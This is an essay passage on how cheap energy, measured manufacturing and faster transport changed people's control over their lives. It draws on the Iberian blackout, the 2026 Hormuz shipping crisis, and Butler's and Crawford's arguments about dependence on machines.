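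In *Seven Centuries of Energy Services*, Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson (2006) studied the United Kingdom from 1300 onwards. They found that the inflation-adjusted price of light fell more than 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while income per person rose fifteenfold. Light therefore became about 45,000 times cheaper relative to income, close to the fall in Nordhaus's series over nearly the same period. The average person in Britain used about 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800.

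Cheap light is good evidence of greater agency, because someone who can afford it can choose whether to read, work or sleep after dark. Most of the fall in the labour cost of light has come since 1800. Over the previous 3,500 years, it fell only about eightfold.

### A hundred servants

Crawford expresses modern energy use in terms of servants. Americans use energy at a rate of roughly 10 kilowatts each, and he takes a labourer's muscle power to be about 100 watts:

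10,000 W ÷ 100 W = 100 servants, working night and day

This compares unlike things. The 10 kilowatts is primary energy, the energy in fuel before anyone has converted it, and only about a third of it ends up as useful work or heat. A labourer, for their part, does not work all night. Someone who delivers 75 watts for eight hours a day averages 25 watts over the full day. The corrected sum is

(10,000 W × 1/3) ÷ (75 W × 8/24) ≈ 3,300 W ÷ 25 W ≈ 130 servants

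Crawford's two simplifications nearly cancel out, so his figure is still about right. It is only approximate because people disagree about what counts as useful. The answer would be 80 servants if the useful share were a fifth, and 200 if it were half.

The ratio is a rough measure of capability. Homes account for only about a fifth of American energy use. Much of the rest goes to factories, offices, freight and the armed forces, where the average American has little say. The ratio also falls when people waste less. American energy use per person has fallen from about 12 kilowatts in the 1970s to a little over 9 now, partly because engines, appliances and buildings improved and partly because some manufacturing moved abroad. By Crawford's method, each American has lost more than twenty servants, but this hardly means that Americans have lost a fifth of their agency over energy.

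In another way, the average understates the change, because it does not show how much power people can now use at the moment they want it. A modest car engine can deliver 75 kilowatts, as much as 1,000 labourers, when the driver wants to overtake, and nothing when the car is parked. No crowd of labourers could do this, whatever they were paid. Anyone who commanded a hundred human servants also did so largely at the expense of the servants' own choices, and using an engine does not require this.

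### When supply depends on the weather again

The power from wind and solar farms comes and goes with the weather, as a miller's did. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects renewable sources, including hydropower, to overtake coal in electricity generation in 2026. Renewables generated 33% of electricity in 2025 and should reach 37% in 2027, according to the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). The agency also warns that El Niño typically reduces wind and hydropower in regions such as Latin America and Southeast Asia.

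Grids help in the same way as trade in grain, because wind farms hundreds of kilometres apart are rarely all still at once. This works poorly for solar panels, because night falls across a whole country at nearly the same time.

Batteries can supply electricity through the evening. Spain uses about 28 gigawatts on average, so running the country on batteries alone for four hours would take about 110 gigawatt-hours of storage. Doing so for a dark, windless week would take about 4,700 gigawatt-hours, over forty times as much, and most of that storage would sit unused for the rest of the year. Operators therefore still rely mainly on reservoirs, imports and plants that burn fuel to cover long gaps in wind and sunlight.

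Operators cannot control the wind or sunshine, but forecasts give them time to prepare other sources. During the solar eclipse of March 2015, German solar output dropped by more than half and then rose by over 10 gigawatts in little more than an hour. Operators knew to the minute when this would happen, and nobody lost power.

Electricity prices give some idea of how well power systems match supply to demand. When wholesale prices are negative, producers pay buyers to take their power, usually because supply and demand cannot adjust quickly enough. In Spain, prices were negative in 17% of hours in the first half of 2026, up from 10% a year earlier. In Sweden and Finland, the share fell from around 6% to 2% as suppliers and users became more flexible. During June's heatwaves, power in several European markets cost $600 more per megawatt-hour in the evening than at midday. The IEA credits strong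 renewable output and fast-growing battery storage for a 45% fall in Australian wholesale prices. Weather-dependent power can evidently be almost as available as power generated on demand, but only where people have built the equipment to support it.

Power plants that burn fuel depend on the weather too. In February 2021, cold froze gas wells and power plants in Texas, and millions of homes lost electricity for days.

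### The Iberian blackout

A grid protects its users when a single power station fails, but they can all lose power if the grid itself fails. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. Restoring it took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to the trade site Digital Substation. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), written by a panel of 49 experts and presented by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over twenty years and the first ever caused by excess voltage.

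Voltage is roughly the electrical equivalent of water pressure. Lightly loaded lines raise it by producing reactive power, which flows back and forth through the grid without doing any net work. To keep voltage down, operators rely on generators and on coils called shunt reactors to absorb reactive power.

That day, Spanish and French operators had been dealing with oscillations, or swings in power and voltage across the grid. Their measures damped the oscillations but also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low and had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32 Spain was using only about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity.

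At 12:32:57 a transformer in Granada tripped, which cut off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later Badajoz lost 727 megawatts, and a second after that five provinces lost another 928. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and made more plants disconnect. Within 24 seconds of the first trip, the Iberian Peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but that measure is meant for a shortage of power and could not correct excess voltage.

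The panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, against 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before plants disconnected. Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional plants, which were supposed to help control the voltage, absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and the rules set no financial penalty for this. Some plants' protective settings also disconnected them too readily.

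Euronews (2026) reported that the blackout started an argument about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The findings mostly support him, though the way renewable plants operated was one of the causes. Cloudy or windless weather played no part. Modern solar and wind plants can help control voltage if regulators require it, and the panel's proposed solutions use existing technology, as ENTSO-E (2026) emphasised.

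Sixteen hours without power once in twenty years is an outage less than 0.01% of the time, a far better record than any windmill's. But this average may not reflect how much fails at once. The blackout stopped trains, lifts, card payments and phone networks together, while the neighbours' ovens and wells still worked when a windmill stopped.

### People without electricity

About 720 million people had no electricity in 2025, according to IEA figures reported in *Rekordmange fikk strøm i Afrika* (Øvrebø, 2026). This was 15 million fewer than the year before, the largest fall since 2020. The number in sub-Saharan Africa fell by 8 million.

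The IEA, the World Bank and UN agencies together counted 655 million people without electricity in 2024, over 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa (World Bank, 2026). The IEA alone had counted 730 million for the same year (*Access to electricity stagnates, leaving globally 730 million in the dark*, 2025). Small solar kits may explain part of the gap. The IEA does not count kits of up to 10 watts as access, according to pv magazine's *Slow progress on access to electricity in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025).

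By the joint count, the number of people without access to electricity has fallen from 1,141 million in 2010 (SEforALL, *Tracking SDG7*, 2026), but progress has slowed. In 2024, 89 million people gained access, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million, largely because of population growth. SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030* projects that 644 million people will lack access in 2030.

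People connected to the grid cannot always get power when they want it. Øvrebø notes that many African countries have frequent outages, and the World Bank notes that many households near a power line cannot afford the connection fee or the wiring. But a solar kit too small for the IEA to count can matter a great deal. A 10-watt panel is worth less than a tenth of one servant in Crawford's terms, yet on a sunny day it might collect 40 watt-hours, enough to run a bright LED lamp for four hours. At Nordhaus's prices for 1800, buying that much light would have taken about 20 hours of work.

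### The fuel shock of 2026

In March 2026, war in the Middle East effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. The world lost more oil per day that month than at the peaks of both 1970s oil shocks combined, according to the IEA's *Energy crisis threatens world’s most vulnerable as cooking fuel shortages grow* (2026). Exports of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) through the strait fell by about 80%. This bottled gas is the main cooking fuel for 3.4 billion people in developing countries.

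About two-thirds of India's LPG had come through the strait in 2025, and the country could store little more than ten days' supply. A ship from the Gulf takes four or five days to reach Mumbai, and one from the United States takes about forty. The Indian government gave households priority over businesses but made households wait at least 25 days between cylinders in cities and 45 in the countryside. Suppliers in Nepal sold cylinders half full. Indian newspapers reported that some people were leaving cities for villages, where wood was easier to find.

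The shock also raised prices for people who bought no fuel from the Gulf. West Africa gets almost none of its LPG there, but the price it paid for LPG imports rose to 70% above the 2025 average because sellers everywhere could charge more. In sub-Saharan Africa, one in eight households that cook with LPG had to spend at least an additional 10% of their income on the fuel.

Bottled gas is much closer to power on demand than firewood is, and India and Indonesia have moved more than 800 million people from dirtier fuels to bottled gas since 2010. These households gained a clean flame they could light instantly, but they came to depend on fuel delivered through a shipping lane. Electric stoves can partly reduce this dependence, and India began a programme to supply 500,000 of them. But the stoves need reliable electricity, and only about a third of African households that cook with LPG and already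 have electricity have a reliable supply.

Governments in 109 countries also took energy measures, according to the IEA, and IEA members released more emergency oil than ever before. In richer countries, the crisis mainly affected prices. Wholesale electricity in the European Union and Japan cost over 30% more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while American prices hardly changed. Boshell (2026) reports in *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?* that the crisis has since led some countries to electrify faster and others to keep using coal for longer.

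Large fuel reserves did not guarantee a steady energy supply either. Iran has the world's second-largest natural gas reserves. Yet by late November 2026, after months of war and an American blockade of Iranian ports, Tehran had scheduled two-hour power cuts three times a week, according to Naharnet's *War-weary Iranians face cuts in electricity, heating gas and even bread* (2026). An official at the state gas company warned that at least 11 provinces would face cuts in heating gas unless people nationwide used 20% less.

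## How control over manufacturing and transport has changed

Engines gave manufacturers as much power as they could pay for, but manufacturers also needed to control the size of parts and the composition of metals. For most of history, craftsmen judged both by hand and eye, but measurement has since replaced much of that judgement. In transport, travellers and merchants went from waiting for good conditions to keeping a timetable.

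### From instinct to measurement

Crawford writes at The Roots of Progress that as late as the nineteenth century, owners of blast furnaces expected their managers to run them by instinct. He cites the autobiography of the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie, who likened these managers to water diviners. In the 1870s Carnegie hired a chemist, who found that some mines with a high reputation sold ore containing 10 to 20% less iron than buyers believed, while some with a poor reputation sold excellent ore. One of Carnegie's own furnaces had been failing because its ore was very pure and workers were adding as much limestone as they would to remove the impurities in poor ore. Chemistry gave Carnegie more control over ironmaking without any new ore, fuel or furnace, and he reckoned that it removed nine-tenths of the uncertainty.

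Phosphorus nearly ruined the first cheap steel. Henry Bessemer announced in 1856 that he could make steel by blowing air through molten iron, but ironmasters who bought licences found that their steel cracked, because their iron contained more phosphorus than the iron Bessemer had happened to use. Chemists identified the fault, and in the late 1870s Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist found a furnace lining that let steelmakers remove the phosphorus. Iron from the Cleveland hills in northern England contained more than 1% phosphorus, whereas common standards for structural steel now allow about 0.04% at most. Makers of silicon for computer chips leave less than one foreign atom in a billion.

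Heat was also hard to measure. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood described a way to gauge the heat of a kiln by how much a small piece of clay shrank in it. By his scale, cast iron melted at nearly 10,000 °C, when the true figure is about 1,200 °C. The device was still useful, because equal shrinkage in two firings meant the kiln had been about equally hot both times. In the 1880s the French chemist Henry Le Chatelier gave furnace operators a thermometer that was both consistent and accurate. It used two platinum-based wires, whose junction produces a voltage that depends on its temperature.

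To shape metal accurately, toolmakers had to use machines to guide the cutting tool instead of guiding it by hand. James Watt could not get a round enough cylinder for his steam engine until the ironmaster John Wilkinson bored one in the 1770s with a cutter on a rigid bar supported at both ends. Watt's partner Matthew Boulton wrote that the error in a 50-inch cylinder was nowhere greater than the thickness of an old shilling, or roughly a millimetre. By about 1800 Henry Maudslay was building lathes in London that held the cutting tool in a sliding carriage and moved it along with a screw.

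Such a lathe needs flat slides, and somebody has to make the first ones with worse tools. Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, publicised a method in 1840 that needs no flat surface to start from. A worker takes three metal plates, coats one with dye, presses it against another and scrapes away the high spots that pick up the dye. If only two plates fit each other, one could be a shallow dome and the other a matching hollow. With three plates this is impossible. Write a, b and c for how far each plate bulges at a given point. Two plates fit when their bulges cancel, so if every pair fits,

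a + b = 0, b + c = 0, a + c = 0

The first two equations give a = c, and the third then gives a = 0, so all three plates are flat. Workers also turn the plates between fittings, because a twisted surface can pass the test in one position. With this method, toolmakers could make better tools than the ones they started with. Carmakers now machine some engine parts to about a hundredth of a millimetre, and the machines that print advanced chips align one layer with the next to about a millionth of a millimetre.

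Accurately made parts can also replace one another. Gunsmiths used to file each part of a gun's lock until it fitted the others, so a soldier with a broken part needed a gunsmith. In the 1820s John Hall made rifles with interchangeable parts at the federal armoury in Harpers Ferry and checked them with dozens of gauges. This method cost more than handwork at first, but the American government paid for it because it wanted guns that soldiers could repair in the field.

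In 1908 Britain's Royal Automobile Club tried the same thing with three Cadillac cars. Mechanics took them apart, mixed the parts, swapped 89 of them for spares from a dealer's stock, rebuilt the cars with spanners and screwdrivers, and drove them for 500 miles. Each car had 721 parts. If each part independently fits with probability p, they all fit with probability

p^721

If 99% of parts were made correctly, workers could assemble fewer than 0.1% of cars without filing parts to fit. That share would rise to 93% if 99.99% of parts were correct. A manufacturer therefore needs extremely reliable parts to make even a fairly reliable product.

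Henry Ford depended on interchangeable parts for the moving assembly line, which in 1913 and 1914 cut the time to assemble a Model T chassis from over twelve hours to about an hour and a half. The car's price fell from $850 to under $300 by the mid-1920s. Many workers hated the line, and Ford had to hire about 52,000 men in 1913 to keep a workforce of around 14,000. He soon roughly doubled their pay to make them stay. Buyers and owners gained more control from precise manufacturing than workers did.

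### Products that nobody can make alone

Manufacturers have divided the work of making a product so finely that no one person could do all of it. Leonard Read argued this in *I, Pencil* (1958), an essay narrated by a pencil. He listed cedar from the American west coast, graphite from Ceylon, clay from Mississippi and rapeseed oil for the eraser from the Dutch East Indies, and concluded that nobody on earth knows how to make a pencil. Read meant this as praise for free markets, in which strangers produce pencils together without anyone in charge.

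Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, tested the idea about fifty years later by trying to build a toaster from raw materials. He took apart a £3.94 toaster, found around 400 parts, and decided to use just five materials in his own: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel. His first attempt at smelting iron failed, so he finished the smelting in a microwave oven. BP would not give him crude oil to make plastic, and he eventually melted plastic waste instead. He got his nickel from Canadian commemorative coins. After nine months and about £1,200, he plugged the toaster into the mains, and it began to melt within seconds.

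A person can make very little alone, as Read and Thwaites argue, but this was already true of a medieval ploughman, who could not smelt the iron for the plough. A forager, by contrast, could make nearly everything the band used. But someone who wants toast has more control with a £4 toaster they don't understand than with complete knowledge of how to smelt iron. How secure that control is depends less on how many people contribute than on whether others can replace them.

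The arithmetic resembles that of the Cadillac. Suppose that a product needs 100 inputs, and that each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. With one supplier for each input, the chance that at least one input runs out is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With two independent suppliers for each, either of which can meet the whole demand, it falls to about 1%. Read's pencil is fairly safe, because many countries can supply wood, clay and graphite. Advanced chips are closer to the first case. In 2019, factories in Taiwan had about 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, according to a 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group. Most of this capacity belonged to one company, TSMC. TSMC prints these chips with extreme-ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and ASML gets their mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss.

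TSMC began making advanced chips in volume in Arizona in late 2024, but it introduced its next generation in Taiwan a year later. A new factory costs $20 billion or more and takes years to build, so customers could not quickly replace Taiwan's output after a war or a large earthquake. A second supplier in Taiwan would not help much, because the same event could stop both.

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets, among other things. China refines about 90% of them and makes a similar share of the magnets. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. By May, Chinese magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan. In October, China announced wider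 rules that would also cover some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. After the American and Chinese presidents met that month, China suspended the new rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licences. In January 2026, it banned exports to Japan's armed forces of goods with military uses, including some rare earths.

Carmakers can also lose production when they run short of a much simpler part. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips that often cost a few cents each. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, and Honda had to halt production at a car factory in Mexico. These chips are not hard to make, but carmakers had approved specific chips for specific parts and could not switch immediately.

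After China interrupted rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, the Japanese government built stocks and financed an Australian producer. This reduced China's share of Japan's supply from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade. Japan gained agency, but it still depended on China for most of its supply, despite being a rich country with a clear warning and years to act.

### Journeys and freight

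Before steam, nobody could predict with much confidence when a ship or a letter would arrive. The historian Pierre Sardella measured how long hundreds of letters took to reach Venice around 1500. Those from Constantinople took between 15 and 81 days, typically about five weeks. A merchant who had heard nothing for two months could not tell whether the ship had sunk or been delayed by a headwind. Crawford notes that most merchant ships stayed near the coast or followed a few routes with seasonal winds. On the Indian Ocean, traders sailed from Arabia to India with the summer monsoon and returned with the winter one, so even a captain who unloaded in a week had to wait months to sail home.

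Travel on land was slow too. According to *Energy and Equity* (Illich, 1973), the journey from Paris to Toulouse took about 200 hours in Roman times, 158 hours by scheduled stagecoach in 1740, and 110 hours by 1830. Road builders and coach operators shortened the journey between 1740 and 1830 without engines, but the faster travel was dangerous. In 1830, 4,150 coaches overturned in France, killing more than a thousand people. The fastest trains now make the journey in under four and a half hours.

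Steam made sea voyages more punctual as well as faster. In the 1820s, sailing packets from Liverpool to New York took about five weeks on average, and sometimes more than two months, because they sailed against the prevailing wind. In 1838 the steamship *Great Western* crossed from Bristol to New York in 15 days. By 1910 the fastest liners took less than five days, and a jet now takes about eight hours. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, shortened the voyage from London to Bombay by about 40%, but it mainly helped steamships because the Red Sea's winds were awkward for sailing ships.

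Freight costs are hard to compare over centuries, because money changes its value. One solution is to calculate how far a carrier could take wheat before the freight cost as much as the wheat itself. An American ton of wheat is about 33.3 bushels, so at a price p per bushel and a freight rate r per ton-mile,

distance = 33.3 × p / r

The Roman figure below comes from maximum prices that the emperor Diocletian set in 301 CE. The historian George Rogers Taylor compiled the wagon and canal rates, and the economists Edward Glaeser and Janet Kohlhase published the modern rail rate. The wheat prices are round figures for each period.

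| Transport | Freight, cents per ton-mile | Wheat, dollars per bushel | Miles before freight equals price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman ox-wagon, 301 | – | – | 300 |
| Wagon, Buffalo to New York, 1817 | 19 | 1.50 | 260 |
| Canal, same route, 1830–50 | 1.7 | 1.10 | 2,200 |
| American railways, 1890 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 3,000 |
| American railways, 2001 | 2.3 | 2.80 | 4,100 |

In 1817, an American with a wagon could move wheat no farther than a Roman could for the same share of its value. Mule-drawn boats on the canal increased that distance about eightfold, but unlike the railway, the canal froze for several months each year. Between 1890 and 2001, rail freight became almost 90% cheaper after inflation, but wheat also became much cheaper, so the distance it could be moved for the same share of its value grew by only about a third.

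Wheat cost 58% more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870 but only 16% more in 1913, according to the economic historians Kevin O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson. By then, British families could eat bread made from American wheat at close to American prices.

Loading a ship was slow and expensive when dockers carried sacks and crates one by one. In April 1956 the American trucking businessman Malcom McLean sent 58 metal containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. By his company's figures, loading cost about 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo. Cranes can move the same container from ship to train to lorry, so goods spend much less time in port and thieves have fewer chances to steal them.

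Modern sea freight is still often late. According to the consultancy Sea-Intelligence, only about half of container ships arrived within a day of schedule in 2024, before the latest war in the Gulf, and the late ones were about five days late on average. But that delay is much smaller than the 66-day gap between Sardella's fastest and slowest letters, and an importer can now track the ship online.

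### Illich's objection to speed

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, thought that fast transport had taken away people's control over their time and movements. He left freight aside and wrote only about passengers. By his reckoning, the typical American man devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. This comes to about 4.7 miles per hour, little better than walking. The sum has a simple general form:

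effective speed = D / (T + C/w)

D is the distance driven in a year, T is the time spent driving and looking after the car, C is the car's annual cost, and w is take-home pay per hour.

Illich does not break down the 1,600 hours, and the total looks too high even for 1973. Driving 7,500 miles at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 300 hours. If traffic jams, parking and repairs took another 300, that would leave 1,000 hours of work to pay for the car. An ordinary American worker earned about $4 an hour before tax, so Illich's driver would have spent roughly $4,000 a year on the car, enough to buy a new one every year.

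American drivers now average about 30 miles and an hour at the wheel per day, according to surveys by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, or 11,000 miles and 365 hours a year. Another hour a week for parking, fuel and repairs makes T about 417 hours. American households spend roughly $6,500 a year on each vehicle, and a worker on the median wage takes home about $20 an hour, which gives

11,000 / (417 + 6,500/20) ≈ 15 miles per hour

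With a new car, which costs about $11,600 a year by the AAA's 2025 estimate, the effective speed is 11 miles per hour. For someone on the federal minimum wage with the cheaper car, it is about 8. Illich therefore exaggerated, but not absurdly. A cyclist, who pays almost nothing, can match the driver of the new car. Illich's argument is more convincing for poor drivers than for rich ones, whose effective speed can approach 26 miles per hour because they spend so little time earning the money for a car.

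Defenders of the car can reply that average speed doesn't measure what people want from it. Someone who has worked 325 hours to pay for a car can reach a hospital 20 miles away in half an hour, rather than walking for most of a day. They can spread the work over the year, but in an emergency they need to travel quickly. A car also carries children and shopping, and about a fifth of Americans live in rural areas, where the alternative to a car was often travelling by horse or being isolated.

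Illich anticipated part of this when he wrote that vehicles "create remoteness which they alone can shrink". Once most patients have cars, the doctor stops making house calls and the hospital moves out of walking distance. People then drive farther to reach the same things, and the extra miles are a burden, though they are counted as a benefit when miles are added up. Illich called this a radical monopoly. Ford could dominate the car market and people would still be free to walk, but in a city planned around cars, they have little choice except to drive or ride.

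American children have lost much of this choice. National travel surveys found that 89% of those who lived within a mile of school usually walked or cycled there in 1969, but only 35% did in 2009. Traffic and parents' attitudes probably each explain some of the fall, but longer distances cannot, because these children all lived close to school. A writer for Resilience who adopted Illich's way of thinking came to see how much time living without a car saved. Only people who can reach work and shops without a car have that option.

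Cars make walking harder to choose in many places, but mostly because of how people have laid out the streets, which voters and planners can slowly change. Illich blamed speed itself, and claimed that equity declines once vehicles exceed 15 miles per hour. The Netherlands is evidence against him. Most Dutch households own a car and the trains are fast, yet people make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle. Dutch planners also made room for cars until the 1970s, when protests over road deaths helped change their policy.

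### When ships cannot pass

International freight depends on a few narrow waterways. About 130 ships a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 and only 6 a day in March, according to *Hormuz disruption deepens global economic strain across trade, prices and finance*, an assessment by the UN's trade and development agency (UNCTAD). Ships can avoid the Red Sea by going round Africa, but the strait is the only way into the Gulf by sea (Humairah, 2026, *Global trade's next top priority*).

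Carriers unloaded wherever they could. Of 81 container ships heading for ports inside the strait on 28 February, 43 switched to other Gulf ports and the rest left the region, according to the Oman Observer (2026). *Cars in Colombo and paint by plane* (The National, 2026) reports that cars from Japan and South Korea bound for Dubai ended up in Sri Lanka. About 5,000 tonnes of French apples for Dubai got stuck on the way. One exporter told the Oman Observer that the fruit could survive a delay of 15 days but not much more, and that the plant-health paperwork was valid only for the original destination country.

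Lorries then replaced part of the sea route. Ships unloaded at ports such as Khor Fakkan and Fujairah, on the Indian Ocean side of the United Arab Emirates, and drivers took the containers over the mountains to Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Lorry movements at Khor Fakkan rose from 100 a day before the war to about 8,500 by the end of July, and the port's weekly traffic rose from 8,000 standard containers to 65,000, according to Bourse & Bazaar Foundation's *As Maritime Trade Struggles, Trucking Is Transforming the Middle East* (2026). The port's operator hired more than 900 people within a fortnight. Operators elsewhere ran short of lorries and drivers, and customs depots struggled with the extra traffic.

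This was an impressive response, but many customers still waited months. Khaleej Times' *Strait of Hormuz disruption* (2026) reports that an estimated half a million standard containers were stranded in the Gulf in April. A building supplier in Qatar expected one rerouted shipment to take another month or two, according to Annahar's *Supply chain disruptions drive rising costs and delays across the Gulf*. The supplier's plywood left Dubai by ship and returned to the same port after weeks at sea. The price of a standard piece of timber rose by about half.

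By November, overall traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was still about 65% below its pre-war level, but Gulf oil exports were only 26% below theirs (Schuler, 2026, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*). Saudi Arabia and the Emirates already had pipelines that bypass the strait, so their oil exporters adapted faster than importers of food and machinery. Gulf governments are now planning more pipelines and larger ports (MarineLink, 2026, *Hormuz Crisis Accelerates Gulf Pipeline and Port Expansion*).

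The Red Sea route was also dangerous. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked ships there from late 2023 to September 2025, and most carriers had gone round Africa, which added an average of 10 to 14 days between Asia and Europe (OSW, 2026). In 2026 many ships took the detour again. A freight forwarder said in *2026年全球海上贸易可能零增长* (冯, 2026) that voyages to Europe that normally took just over 30 days were taking about 50. The fastest tea clippers of 1866 took 99 days from Fuzhou to London, about twice as long as modern ships take even with the detour.

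Weather can still interrupt shipping too. In the first week of August 2026, the tonnage passing through the Panama Canal was 43% below its second-quarter level, which *全球海运贸易今年或“零增长”，罕见四条主要航道同时受阻* (潘, 2026) attributes to climatic conditions. *UNCTAD Forecasts Zero Growth in Global Maritime Trade in 2026* (Schuler, 2026) reports that UNCTAD still expects container trade to grow by 3.3% in 2026, although spot freight rates more than doubled between January and August. Most goods therefore still arrive, but later and at a higher price. If ship fuel stays 70 to 80% more expensive until the end of 2027, UNCTAD expects this to raise consumer prices by 0.19% worldwide and by almost twice as much, 0.35%, in the least developed countries.

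## Whether dependence on machines cancels the gain

A family that cooks on bottled gas has more control over its dinner than one that gathers wood, but it relies on equipment and strangers it cannot replace. In a June 1863 letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, imagined where such reliance might lead.

### Butler's case against machines

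Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* reprints the letter, *Darwin among the Machines*. Butler had recently read *On the Origin of Species*, and he began by claiming that machines develop like species, but much faster. The lever had led to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, and the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century to the pocket watch. Some machines kept useless remnants of earlier parts, such as the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had once been a broad base for the pipe to stand on. In his account, usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals. People kept the better designs, looked after them, and gave them more and more power to regulate themselves.

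Butler then predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and build them, and he thought people would probably be better off than in their "present wild state". The people in his prediction live well but decide nothing, so Butler was separating well-being from agency more than a century before Sen did.

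Every day more people were spending their lives tending machines, and Butler thought machines would eventually rule. He therefore called for people to destroy every machine immediately. He answered the objection that this was impossible by saying that, if so, people were already slaves.

This last step is the weakest, because needing something too much to give it up does not mean being ruled by it. Butler also wrote that machines would fare at least as badly without people as people would without animals, so if need did mean being ruled, people would also rule machines.

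Butler developed the idea in *The Book of the Machines*, three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). A professor in an imaginary country writes a treatise against machines, a civil war follows, and the winners scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, explains that Butler had the professor answer the objection that machines cannot breed by comparing a complicated machine to "a city or society". He argues that no machine has to copy itself if machines collectively make other machines, much as some plants need bees to reproduce.

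The professor also explains why people keep improving machines that may harm them. Improving them is profitable, and a manufacturer who refuses will lose business to competitors who do it. So although each owner can choose whether to improve their machines, no single owner can stop the process.

He adds that steam power has let the population grow. Taking it away would not return people to their earlier condition, because there would now be too many of them to feed. For the same reason, early farmers in a crowded valley could not go back to foraging. This is a better argument than the one in the letter, because it explains, without assuming that machines are in charge, why people cannot give them up. It also identifies a real drawback, since people who adopt a technology can lose the option of living without it.

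### Machines as limbs

In July 1865, between the letter and the novel, Butler took the opposite view in a second article in *The Press*, *Lucubratio Ebria* (Latin for something like "drunken night thoughts"). He argued that machines are extra limbs that people make and keep outside their bodies, and that it is a mistake to treat them as living rivals. A pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot "which five hundred may own at once". On this view, passengers depend on a train as they depend on their own legs, and this does not make them slaves to it.

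The comparison works well for spectacles, which the wearer owns and controls. It works less well for the train, because none of the five hundred passengers decides when it leaves or where it goes. Butler did notice that the extra limbs were unequally shared, since a New Zealander had to be rich to go to England whenever he liked.

Butler seems to have believed much more in the idea that machines are extra limbs than in the idea that they will rule us. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory that machines will supplant people "obviously absurd". He wrote that he had first developed it "for mere fun" and had put it in *Erewhon* to show how plausible a bad argument can look. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler. He had a motive for playing the theory down, because some reviewers thought he was mocking Darwin,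 whom he then admired. But he also complained publicly, in the preface to the novel's second edition, that reviewers had missed his example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

Butler jokingly presented *Lucubratio Ebria* as the product of a late glass of whisky. In a covering letter, which his friend Festing Jones printed alongside *Darwin among the Machines*, he wrote that he had weighed nearly every sentence and that the work was "done upon tea". In 1901 he recalled that a second article on machines, presumably *Lucubratio Ebria*, had led him to a theory of heredity that he still thought sound.

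An argument can be good even if its author was joking, and others have since made Butler's first argument in earnest.

### Influence, dependence and subjection

In a reply to Butler at The Roots of Progress, Crawford argues that if people are slaves to their machines, then the peasant is a slave to the weather and the soil, and the forager to wild plants and game. He says that calling every outside constraint slavery makes the concept meaningless. In his view, people are liberated when they go from living at the mercy of chance to living by systems of their own design.

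This is a good reply to Butler's claim that need proves servitude, because everyone has always needed something. But it does not show that all needs are alike. The owner of a power station can threaten to withhold electricity, while nobody can threaten to withhold the weather. Crawford's peasant is also an awkward example, because many peasants were unfree. Serfs were unfree because a lord held them to the land by law, rather than because they depended on the soil.

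Something influences people if it changes what they do, as a traffic light does. People depend on something if they need it and cannot readily replace, repair or leave it, as many diabetics depend on insulin. They are subject to someone who can decide what happens to them without having to answer to them. A diabetic would be subject to a sole supplier who could cut off insulin at will, but not to the insulin itself. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that such power takes away people's freedom even if its holder is kind and never uses it. By this standard, Butler's well-treated human pets would be unfree.

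A machine could be the master in this sense only if it acted on goals of its own, and the machines of 1863 did not. If the workers who tended them were subject to anyone, it was to the mill owners.

To judge how far people depend on a system, one can ask whether its users can understand it, repair it, change it or leave it, and then whether anyone can. The answers differ a great deal between a forager's range, a premodern peasant's field and a modern power grid:

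| | Forager's range | Peasant's field | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Users know it intimately, but nobody can explain a drought | Users know the soil, but nobody knows what causes blight | Few users do, but engineers do between them |
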